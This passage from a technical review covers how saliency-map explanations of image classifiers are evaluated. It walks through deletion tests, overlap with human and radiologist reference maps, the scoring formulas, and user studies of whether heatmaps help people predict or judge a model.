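*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports a similar disagreement in networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. Two convolutional networks both averaged 90.1% accuracy across the nine classes, but their Grad-CAM highlights fell on different parts of the wafer. Each network's highlight stayed in nearly the same place whatever the defect. On one wafer with a defect in the centre, Grad-CAM highlighted the lower left for DenseNet121, while occlusion on the same network highlighted the centre. Occlusion is more believable here because it directly measures how hiding a region changes the score.

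The study also ran the deletion test on four networks, each with a method chosen to suit its design. ViT-Tiny is an ordinary vision transformer. Swin-Tiny is a transformer that keeps its information in a grid, as a convolutional network does, so Grad-CAM works on it. A smaller area under the deletion curve is better.

| Network and method | Area, pixels set to zero | Area, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
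| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 |

When pixels were replaced with zeros, rollout on the transformer did about twice as well as Grad-CAM on the other networks. RISE gave similar results on all four networks, so the gap came mainly from how well each method suited its network, rather than from the networks alone. When pixels were blurred instead, the ResNet came first and the transformer almost last. The researchers suggest that blurring a small defect leaves part of it visible, which lowers the score of a map that marks the defect precisely. Zero stands for the background in these wafer pictures, so it is a more natural way to remove a defect than blurring, but ordinary photographs have no equivalent value.

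The results didn't carry over to photographs of manufactured products either. RISE had beaten every other method on the wafers, but here Grad-CAM beat it on all three networks that keep a grid, scoring 0.413 against 0.886 on the ResNet, for example. On the transformer, Rollout now did worse than RISE, scoring 0.770 against 0.656. This comparison used only one training run per network. Still, a method's win in a published comparison gives little assurance that it will work on a different network or different pictures.

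### A minimum set of checks

A developer should run most of these checks once for each combination of method, network and type of picture. Finding out whether a map that passes them also helps people requires tests with people.

| Check | Bad result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize all the weights and confirm that the scores change | The map stays almost the same | The map mostly reflects the photograph or the network's design, not what the network learned |
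| Delete pixels in the map's order, in random order and in an edge detector's order | The map's order does no better than the others | The map hasn't found the pixels this network needs |
| Repeat the deletion with a different fill | A different method wins | The fill is affecting the result, so the test can't rank the methods |
| Plant a cue and confirm that the network uses it | The map misses the cue | The method could also miss real shortcuts of that kind |
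| Compute the map twice | The highlight moves | The method needs more samples |
| Compute the map with a second method | The two maps disagree | One may be wrong, or they may answer different questions |
| Train the network again, or train a different design | The map changes but the accuracy doesn't | The networks may use different evidence, so the explanation holds for one network only |

When a particular label matters, the developer should also test the highlight on that photograph. In Molnar's picture of the dog behind the book, Grad-CAM highlighted the book. To test this, the developer would paint out the book and the dog separately, using more than one fill for each. If the greyhound score falls only when the dog is painted out, the highlight is wrong, but if it falls when the book is painted out, the network did depend on that part of the picture.

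## Measuring overlap with the regions people use

Painting out the book can show whether the network depended on that part of the picture, but not whether a person would accept it as a reason for "greyhound". Nourani and colleagues checked what people would accept by having 14 raters judge every highlight, which is slow for thousands of pictures and must be repeated for each new attribution method. It takes less work to have people mark the important regions once, creating a human reference map, and let a program compare every saliency map with it. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, add that people who mark a picture before seeing any highlight can't be swayed by it.

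### Collecting the reference map

Many photograph collections already come with a box or an outline around each object. These are the easiest reference maps to obtain, but they record where an object is rather than which parts of it people use to recognize it.

Free drawing comes closer to that. Mohseni and Ragan had 10 people each mark the same 100 photographs, five from each of 20 categories, with a stylus on a tablet. They asked people to circle the area most important for recognizing the object, or the area without which they couldn't recognize it. These areas can differ, since a cat's face may be its most important part, yet most people would recognize the cat with its face covered. Mohseni and Ragan added up the drawings, so a pixel counts for more when more people circled it. They also trimmed the drawings to the object's exact contour, which removes slips of the hand but would also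 remove any background that somebody had circled on purpose.

*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) collected far more maps through an online game called ClickMe. Players see a photograph with its label and paint over the parts that best identify the object. A neural network receives only the painted parts, and players earn more points the sooner it recognizes the object. A round ends after seven seconds if the network hasn't recognized it, which happened 47% of the time. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. This averages only about 2.4 maps per photograph, so the map for any one picture reflects the opinions of two or three people.

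The players nearly always marked animals' faces, even those of snakes, and they favoured the wheels, engines and cockpits of vehicles. The maps correlated strongly with those from Clicktionary, an earlier version of the game in which the partner was another person. This suggests that the players were showing what they would use themselves rather than learning what worked on the network.

Linsley and colleagues also tested whether the painted regions are enough for people to recognize the object. They flashed partly hidden pictures at 120 people, who had about half a second to decide whether each one contained an animal. The visible parts came from ClickMe for one group and, for the other, from a record of what attracts people's attention when they look at pictures without a task. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, while the other group needed the whole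 picture. The regions that attract attention are therefore a poor substitute for the regions that identify the object.

Eye tracking records where people look without relying on their opinions about what is important. But people also look around a picture just to find out what is in it, and their gaze depends on the task. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some described the scene, and others said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The average gaze maps of the two groups had a correlation of only 0.66 for the same pictures.

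For medical images, the reference regions have to come from experts. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods for chest x-rays* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps with the gaze of five radiologists. On one of its measures, Grad-CAM agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other, though the comparison did not separate one disease from another. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), two radiologists instead outlined every visible sign of 10 conditions. Other radiologists then independently outlined the same signs and marked the most representative point of each.

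### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a picture has 100 cells. People marked 20 of them as important, and an attribution method highlighted 25, of which 15 are among the 20. Boggust and colleagues describe such a case with three scores, which together make up their method, Shared Interest. G is the set of cells that people marked, S is the set of highlighted cells, and the bars count cells:

intersection over union = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

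human region covered = |G ∩ S| / |G|

highlight inside the human region = |G ∩ S| / |S|

The two sets together contain 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 cells, so the intersection over union is 15/30 = 0.50. The table compares this highlight with two worse ones.

| Highlight | Cells in common | Intersection over union | Human region covered | Highlight inside the human region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cells, mostly on the region | 15 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
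| 80 cells, including the whole region | 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 25 cells chosen at random | about 5 | about 0.13 | about 0.25 | about 0.20 |

The 80-cell highlight covers the whole human region because it covers almost everything, so coverage shouldn't be reported alone. On Mohseni and Ragan's 100 photographs, LIME's highlights covered 0.58 of the human regions, but only 0.39 of the highlighted area was inside them. In one cat picture, two of the highlighted patches weren't on the cat.

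All three scores require a threshold to separate highlighted cells from the rest, and the choice of threshold can change the scores as much as it changes the picture. Other measures avoid this problem.

The pointing game checks only whether the most important pixel lies inside the human region. The hit rate is the share of pictures in which it does. In the example, a random guess would hit 20% of the time. The pointing game can give a very different result from intersection over union. In one X-ray from Saporta and colleagues, the highlight for fluid around the lung had an intersection over union of only 0.078 with the radiologists' outline, but it counted as a hit because its peak was inside the outline.

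A program can also add up the importance inside the human region and divide by the total, which is the mass accuracy of Arras and colleagues with a human region in place of the planted cue. Large regions get high values by default. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, therefore divide the result by the share of the picture that the region occupies:

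enrichment = share of importance inside the region / share of the picture inside the region

If the 25 highlighted cells are equally important and the others have no importance, the enrichment is 0.60/0.20 = 3. A map that gives every cell equal importance has an enrichment of 1.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels in the two maps. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

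where n is the number of pixels and d is the difference between a pixel's rank in one map and its rank in the other. Suppose people rank four cells in the order ear, eye, fur, wall, and the saliency map ranks them eye, ear, fur, wall. Two cells are off by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. The measure ignores how large the differences in importance are, so the order of two nearly irrelevant patches of wall counts as much as the order of the ear and the eye.

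The choice of reference map can matter more than the choice of measure. Suppose a cat fills 40 of the 100 cells and its face fills 8. One highlight covers exactly the face, and another covers 80 cells, including the whole cat.

| Highlight | Intersection over union with the cat's outline | Intersection over union with the face |
|---|---|---|
| The face | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 80 cells | 0.50 | 0.10 |

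If people recognize cats by their faces, scoring against the outline gives the better highlight a lower score. When only outlines are available, the share of the highlight inside the outline is a safer score. That share is 1.00 for the face and 0.50 for the blob.

### The ceiling and the floor

Two people would not mark exactly the same regions of an image. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, measured how well people agree by repeatedly splitting the ClickMe players into two random halves and comparing the halves' maps. The average rank correlation was 0.66. They divided each network's correlation with the human maps by this number, so a network scores 100% if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

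Percentages of the ceiling can't be compared across studies unless the ceilings are similar. Christian and colleagues compared one person's gaze with another's, which is much noisier than comparing groups, and got ceilings of only 0.27 and 0.25. Their best model had a correlation of 0.24 with people's gaze in one task, or 89% of the ceiling. The best network in Fel and colleagues' study had a similar correlation, about 0.25, but this was only 38% of that study's ceiling.

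A method can also outperform human experts on this measure. For consolidation, a condition in which part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, Grad-CAM's outlines overlapped the reference outlines 56% better than those of the second group of radiologists did. This is presumably because the signs of consolidation have vague borders that radiologists draw differently.

People hardly agree on some labels. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026), 33 people marked the regions of paintings that matched a word, then ranked seven heatmaps by how well they reflected those regions. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings was 0.71 for "snake" but low for "lustful". People also made mistakes, and a correct heatmap would score lower for disagreeing with them. For example, in a Botticelli painting of the dead Christ with several mourning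 women, some participants marked the wrong women as the Virgin Mary.

A map that uses no information about the network or the particular photograph can still score better than one might expect, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into one blob near the centre and used it as the "explanation" for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested did better.

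### Sorting pictures by overlap and label

An overlap score is more useful when combined with whether the model's label was right. Boggust and colleagues use both to sort images into eight cases. Their examples compare LIME's highlights on ImageNet images with the boxes around the objects, which serve as the human regions.

| Overlap | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight and region nearly match | A trailer truck, almost all of it highlighted | A moped labelled "motor scooter", with the moped highlighted |
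| Highlight covers only part of the region | A tractor, with a tyre highlighted | A shopping cart labelled "whippet", with the faces of two dogs in the cart highlighted |
| Highlight covers the region and its surroundings | A streetcar, with the tracks also highlighted | A trailer truck labelled "harvester", with the field also highlighted |
| Hardly any overlap | A snowmobile, with a helmet highlighted | A moped labelled "church", with a church in the background highlighted |

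The classifier identifies the snowmobile correctly, but for an odd reason. This would count as a success in accuracy figures, although the classifier might fail on a snowmobile without a rider. Its error on the moped labelled "motor scooter" has a sensible reason, and the labels may be at fault, since the two classes are hard to tell apart.

Boggust and colleagues tried the sorting with a dermatologist and a classifier that distinguished melanoma from harmless skin lesions. Among correctly classified images with hardly any overlap, the highlights often fell on artefacts that appeared only in pictures of harmless lesions. The dermatologist could tolerate a few such cases, but there were so many that the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." Someone looking through images at random might have missed the pattern or thought it was rare.

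But the dermatologist did not consider every mismatch with the outline a fault. Some highlights included skin around the lesion, and cancerous cells can extend beyond its visible border, so the classifier might have been using changes that doctors miss.

The sorting depends on how reliable the highlights are. Boggust and colleagues computed LIME with Quickshift superpixels. In Telnoff and colleagues' tests on documents, the rankings from this combination agreed poorly from one run to the next. Some pictures might therefore change groups if LIME were run again, so a large group of odd cases is better evidence than any single picture in it.

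### More accurate networks match people less

Of the 84 networks Fel and colleagues tested, DenseNet121 matched the ClickMe maps best, at 38% of the human ceiling. People mostly marked faces and useful parts, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the surroundings. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached only 22% of the ceiling, the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

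Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same turning point in a larger collection of networks. The match with people improved with accuracy up to a network trained to resist images designed to fool it. That network accounted for about half the variation in the human maps. At higher accuracy, the match fell steeply. The researchers suggest that the most accurate networks rely increasingly on features that people don't use, such as background textures and watermarks.

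Both studies computed the networks' maps from gradients, which are noisy and work especially badly on transformers. Some of the decline could therefore come from worse explanations of newer networks rather than from those networks using stranger evidence. That can't explain the whole decline, because ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. Fel and colleagues also found a decline without using saliency maps. They showed people and networks pictures in which only some of the important regions were visible, and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of those regions were revealed. Linsley and colleagues report that networks also get worse at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains once their classification accuracy passes about 70%.

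The ClickMe evidence comes largely from one research group, and its networks differ in many ways besides accuracy. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier studies, compares networks with the same design and training pictures. They differ only in how much of the training went into predicting labels and how much into learning what images generally look like. The match with the ClickMe maps was best when learning what images look like had a weight of 0.3, and worse when either goal had all the weight. A poor match with people is therefore partly a result of what researchers train networks to do, not an inevitable consequence of accuracy. Training on the human maps themselves also improves the match.

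Models that write about images don't clearly follow the same trend. Christian and colleagues trained four small captioning models on the same data, pairing each of two image processors with each of two text writers. An LSTM is an older kind of text network that processes a sentence one word at a time. The table shows how well each model's attention matched people's gaze, as a percentage of the human ceiling.

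| Image part | Text part | Describing the scene | Saying what a person is attending to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | LSTM | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| Transformer | LSTM | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 60.3 | 73.8 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 46.8 | 56.6 |

Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, which have more than a hundred times as many parameters, did about as well as the best of these models.

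The LSTM models' high scores are less impressive than they look. Their attention was spread almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 patches, whereas people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches, so such a map can score well even if the differences are too small to see in a heatmap. In the describing task, a formula that only measures how much each part of the picture stands out did as well as the best model. Attention weights also may not show what determined a model's output, so these results are better evidence of where models and people direct their attention than of their reasons.

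### Expert marks on chest X-rays

In medicine, a highlight in the wrong place could mislead a doctor, so overlap with expert marks matters more in practice. Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 was generally the best combination, but across the 10 conditions its intersection over union was on average 27% lower than that of a second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on signs that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

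Poor classification does not fully explain the gap. The classifier was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but Grad-CAM's hit rate for them was only 36%, possibly in part because its grid is too coarse for a thin tube. The outlines are still used as a benchmark, for example in tests of *MedicalPatchNet*, a classifier designed to produce its own explanations.

Chapagai and colleagues repeated the pointing game on 520 of these findings with two newly trained networks. The peak of the Grad-CAM map was inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

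They mainly asked whether a hospital could detect wrong diagnoses by checking whether the maps are sensible. They tested this on X-rays from the training hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Nobody has outlined the disease on a new patient's X-ray, so they used enrichment within the chest area, which software can find. For the convolutional network, the table shows how often a correct positive diagnosis scored higher than an incorrect one, and guessing would give 0.5. Confidence is the distance between the class score and the threshold for a positive diagnosis.

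| X-rays from | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was useful only in Hanoi, and even there the network's confidence was more useful. Adding enrichment to a warning system based on confidence did not meaningfully improve it at any site, and made it worse in Hanoi. The chest is a large region, and fewer than 3% of this network's positive diagnoses had an enrichment below 1, so a tighter region might work better. But a highlight on the lungs gives a doctor little reason to conclude that the diagnosis is right.

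### What low overlap can mean

When a highlight misses the human region, the classifier may have used other evidence, or the attribution method may have shown the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these causes. The human marks can also be incomplete. Those for the lesions, for example, may have left out relevant skin around them.

Overlap is therefore a bad way to choose the most faithful method. If a cat classifier relies on the sofa, a method that correctly highlights the sofa gets an overlap of 0, while an edge detector that traces the cat gets a high score. Developers have to alter the picture to find out which cause is responsible, as in the example of the dog behind the book.

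Sometimes no method could produce a good highlight. In a painting of the crucifixion, the heatmaps for "thief" were weak and inconsistent. Schneider concludes that CLIP hasn't learned a concept of "thief" that applies to such scenes.

Overlap can still help a developer choose which of several thousand pictures to inspect. It can also help show what a classifier has learned. In one of Boggust and colleagues' demonstrations, the user marks a region and the program lists the classes whose saliency maps fit it best. Marking just a dog's snout returned dog breeds, and marking a person's hat in the same photograph returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet".

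Overlap can also predict which maps people will find sensible. Schneider scored the same seven methods by how often they produced a box that overlapped the annotated one by at least 0.30. On one collection of paintings, CLIP Surgery, a method designed for CLIP, scored highest at 52%, and LeGrad, a gradient method for transformers, scored 44%. Grad-CAM and two of its variants scored lowest, between 24% and 27%. The people who ranked the heatmaps also put CLIP Surgery and LeGrad near the top and the Grad-CAM family at the bottom.

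## Testing what people learn from the picture

People may find a heatmap sensible and still learn nothing from it about the classifier. To find out what they learn, researchers have to give them a task that uses it. The table lists four kinds of test, starting with the one that provides the weakest evidence that a heatmap is useful.

| Test | What people do | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
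|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Say how satisfied they are with the map, or how much they trust the model | People like the map | Whether they learned anything true |
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's answers on new images | People learned something about how the model behaves | Whether this helps them in their work |
| Spotting a faulty model | Judge whether a model is sound, or say what it relies on | The map can expose this fault | Whether it would expose other faults |
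| Deciding with the model's help | Label images, or accept and reject the model's labels | People decide better with the map | Whether they understand the model |

All four tests need two comparison groups. One group sees the images and the model's answers without a map, because people can learn a lot from those alone. In an experiment with 120 people, *CX-ToM* (2021) found that saliency maps did not increase justified trust in an image recognition system any more than showing people the system's answers did.

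The other group sees an uninformative map, such as random highlights, because any highlight can look like a reason for the prediction. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested this with people judging whether texts were deceptive. Highlighting random words significantly increased their trust in a program's predictions. Without the random highlights for comparison, the researchers could have attributed an increase in trust to the program's real explanations when any highlighting might have caused it.

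### What ratings measure

Ratings are the easiest results to collect. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students how strongly they agreed that a map gave them enough information to understand the model's decision. These ratings measure whether the students felt informed, but a student who misread the map could agree as strongly as one who read it correctly.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five ways of explaining software that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. On a scale from 1 to 5, the saliency map had the lowest average score (3.62), and a map of the software's certainty about each area had the highest (4.18). In a separate ranking, the surgeons didn't significantly prefer the saliency map to the outlines alone.

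The researchers drew all the explanations by hand, and every surgeon saw the same still image. The ratings therefore show which kind of information surgeons think they would want, which is useful to know before building anything, but the study didn't test how a computed map would affect an operation.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known test of whether people can spot a faulty model comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

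In "Why Should I Trust You?", graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course saw 10 predictions from a classifier that labeled animals as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's highlights and answered the same questions.

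| | Before the highlights | After the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group, so other causes can't be ruled out, although the highlights are the obvious explanation for such a large change. The same people answered twice, so some may have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated question as a hint that something was wrong. The students also never saw a reliable classifier, so we can't tell whether LIME's highlights would have lowered their trust in that too.

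Another experiment in the paper gave online workers a better alternative to choose. They compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist ones. The worse classifier had done better on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%), partly because it relied on details such as authors' names, but on new websites it was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the other. Workers who saw explanations from both were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world.

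Müller describes two later image experiments in which people decided whether to recommend a model for sale. Saliency maps made them less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a normal one, so the maps didn't simply make people more suspicious of models in general. But even with the maps, people didn't completely reject the biased model.

### Predicting the model's answers

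In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which is about models that use tables of data, also describes counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes the input to get a different answer. With a photograph, the person might choose what to paint out so that the model's answer changes from "wolf" to "husky".

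People can do well on a forward simulation test without learning anything about the model from the explanation. If the model is usually right, they can predict its answers just by recognizing the animal in the photograph. If they can see the map while they predict, the map itself may reveal the answer. For example, a method that coloured a photograph red whenever the model answered "wolf" would get a perfect score.

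Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed their experiments to avoid both problems. They recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed data from the 723 who passed their checks. Each participant studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new ones, and did this three times. Some participants saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw maps of the new images. Where people might already know the animals, the researchers made sure the model was wrong on half of the images, so recognizing the animal didn't help.

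The utility score compares people who studied with maps to people who studied the same images without them:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's answer on a new image x. ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who studied K images with maps, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who studied them without maps. P is the share of new images on which the person and the model agree. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

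In the husky and wolf task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the model's answers after the first, second and third rounds. People without maps predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. Dividing the score with maps by the score without them gives ratios of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. The overall utility is the area under the curve of these ratios, which here equals their average, 1.34.

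The table shows the overall scores for three tasks. The first used a husky and wolf classifier with a background bias like the one in the LIME experiment. In the second, a model distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a network trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
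| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the husky and wolf task, people did significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no map. In the leaf task, they did significantly better with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. No method helped in the fox task. The ranking may have changed between the first two tasks because a broad blob is enough to point out snow, whereas showing the veins and edges of a leaf takes finer detail.

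The uninformative map marked whatever stood out in the image, without using the model. Colin and colleagues conclude from its low score that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but this is too strong, because on the leaves people did about as well with this map as with no map. With the huskies, the map may also have drawn attention to the animal when the answer lay in the background. The result does rule out the simpler worry that any highlight helps people learn more by keeping them interested.

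The researchers also examined why the maps failed with the foxes. For each method and task, they measured how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. The more alike they looked, the less useful the maps were. If two species have similar ears, highlighting a fox's ear is little help because it shows where the model found evidence but not what that evidence was. However, the analysis covers only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, such as the subject and the kind of error the model made.

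Some tests measure only whether people can read a heatmap, although they resemble forward simulation. Bilgiç and colleagues showed 200 people photographs containing at least two objects, each photograph with a heatmap for one of its objects, and asked which class the model was focusing on. A correct answer shows that the heatmap points clearly to one object, but not that the person could predict what the model would do with another photograph.

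### Trusting the model when it is wrong

People often use explanations to decide whether to accept a model's answer. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments with 50 people each to test whether explanations help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They usually hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their own knowledge.

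In one task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct one. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM on photographs of birds and on ImageNet.

| | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the model's answer | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
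| Picked the correct answer out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |

With the bird images, people believed the model's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones. The maps helped least when the model was wrong. In those cases, people picked the correct answer about as often as they would have by guessing (25% of the time).

Kim and colleagues describe people's willingness to believe the model as confirmation bias, and say that explanations create trust. The experiments can't show that the maps caused the trust, because no group judged the model's answers without seeing maps. The researchers left out that group because people with neither class names nor explanations would have had no basis for judging. Some people may say yes about two thirds of the time out of habit. The small difference in how often people said yes to right and wrong answers is better evidence, because such a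 habit would not hide a difference that people could see.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. They rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but 3.5 after seeing their results.

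A cleaner way to measure the effect of a map is to give everyone the model's prediction and only some people the map. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants looked at 18 photographs of faces and decided whether each person had one of five genetic syndromes or none. They first answered without help. Then one group saw only the model's prediction, while the other also saw saliency maps and scores for regions of the face. If the second group improves more, the difference can be attributed to the explanations. Comparing that group with unaided people would instead measure the combined effect of the prediction and the explanations.

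Doctors' opinions of maps are also poor predictors of how the maps affect decisions. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, 88% of participants agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet half trusted incorrect diagnoses that came with explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Highlighting methods were more often linked to favourable opinions than to better decisions, and their effect on overreliance was unclear. Explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts improved both opinions and objective results in several studies. The reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

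### Which tasks benefit

Müller's review is the broadest summary of how saliency maps affect people's performance on images. It covers 68 studies found up to February 2024 and excludes ratings of trust or satisfaction. Of these studies, 47 compared maps with no explanation:

| Result | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| A cost | 14 | 29.8% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |

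The shares add up to 155% because one study can count under several results. For example, if maps helped people predict a model's mistakes but not its correct answers, the study counts under both "a benefit" and "no effect". A large benefit throughout a study also counts the same as a small one in a single condition. The 55.3% is therefore not the chance that a map will help, and Müller warns against reading much into these percentages.

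The kind of task matters more.

| Task | Did maps help? |
|---|---|
| Finding a bias or fault in a model | Usually |
| Learning how a model correctly separates similar classes | Yes |
| Understanding why a model confuses similar classes | No |
| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing evidence |
| Classifying difficult images, including medical ones | Usually not |
| Learning to distinguish similar classes oneself | Yes |

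Maps helped most when people needed to know which part of the image the model used. A map makes it easy to see when a model relies on a shortcut in the background, and it can show a student learning to tell two birds apart which part to compare. It is less useful when it only marks an object people can already see, such as a chair in a photograph.

The effect also depends on whether the model is right. Maps usually helped people more with the model's wrong answers when they were judging the model, but helped them classify images themselves only when the model was right. For example, a highlight can show a developer that the model used the wrong part of an X-ray, but it can also lead a doctor to see a disease that isn't there.

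Some of the reported benefits come from weak comparisons. The two studies in which maps helped people classify everyday objects compared participants' performance only with chance. In one, participants chose between four answers labelled "class 1" to "class 4", so the maps were the only information they had. Just over half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. The review therefore gives better evidence about which tasks suit saliency maps than about how much the maps help.

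### Mathematical scores and usefulness

Tests with people take time, so researchers would like to replace them with scores that a program can compute, but the evidence for doing so is poor. Colin and colleagues compared each method's utility with its result in the deletion test and found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well Grad-CAM's highlights fitted the object and how confident people were in the model's answers.

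Kares and colleagues compared ratings, performance and mathematical scores in one experiment. They randomly assigned 166 people, mostly graduates in information technology, to see maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with maps, then estimated the network's accuracy on that class and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

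| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier, out of 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the maps, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in the accuracy estimates, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical scores on which it was best, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than the other two, and to fewer wrong predictions about single photographs than LIME. Yet guided backpropagation did best in most of the mathematical comparisons, including the deletion test. All the differences in performance were small. Because no group worked without maps, the experiment shows which method was most helpful but not whether any of them was better than having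 no map.

The researchers also checked whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. Better deletion scores went with smaller errors for two of the three methods, and so did having more of the highlight inside the object's box. Several other scores showed the opposite pattern. With LIME, for example, better insertion scores went with larger errors. These links are all weak evidence, because each is based on only 12 classes, and some classes may have been easier to judge for reasons unrelated to the maps.

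Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, also found that people and programs ranked methods differently. They showed 62 people photographs of happy and angry faces with most of the pixels hidden, and gradually revealed the pixels that each method ranked highest. People recognized the emotion best with guided backpropagation and worst with plain gradients. When the network classified the same masked pictures, no method was clearly best. But guided backpropagation partly traces edges, which may make an expression easy to recognize regardless of what the network used to classify it.

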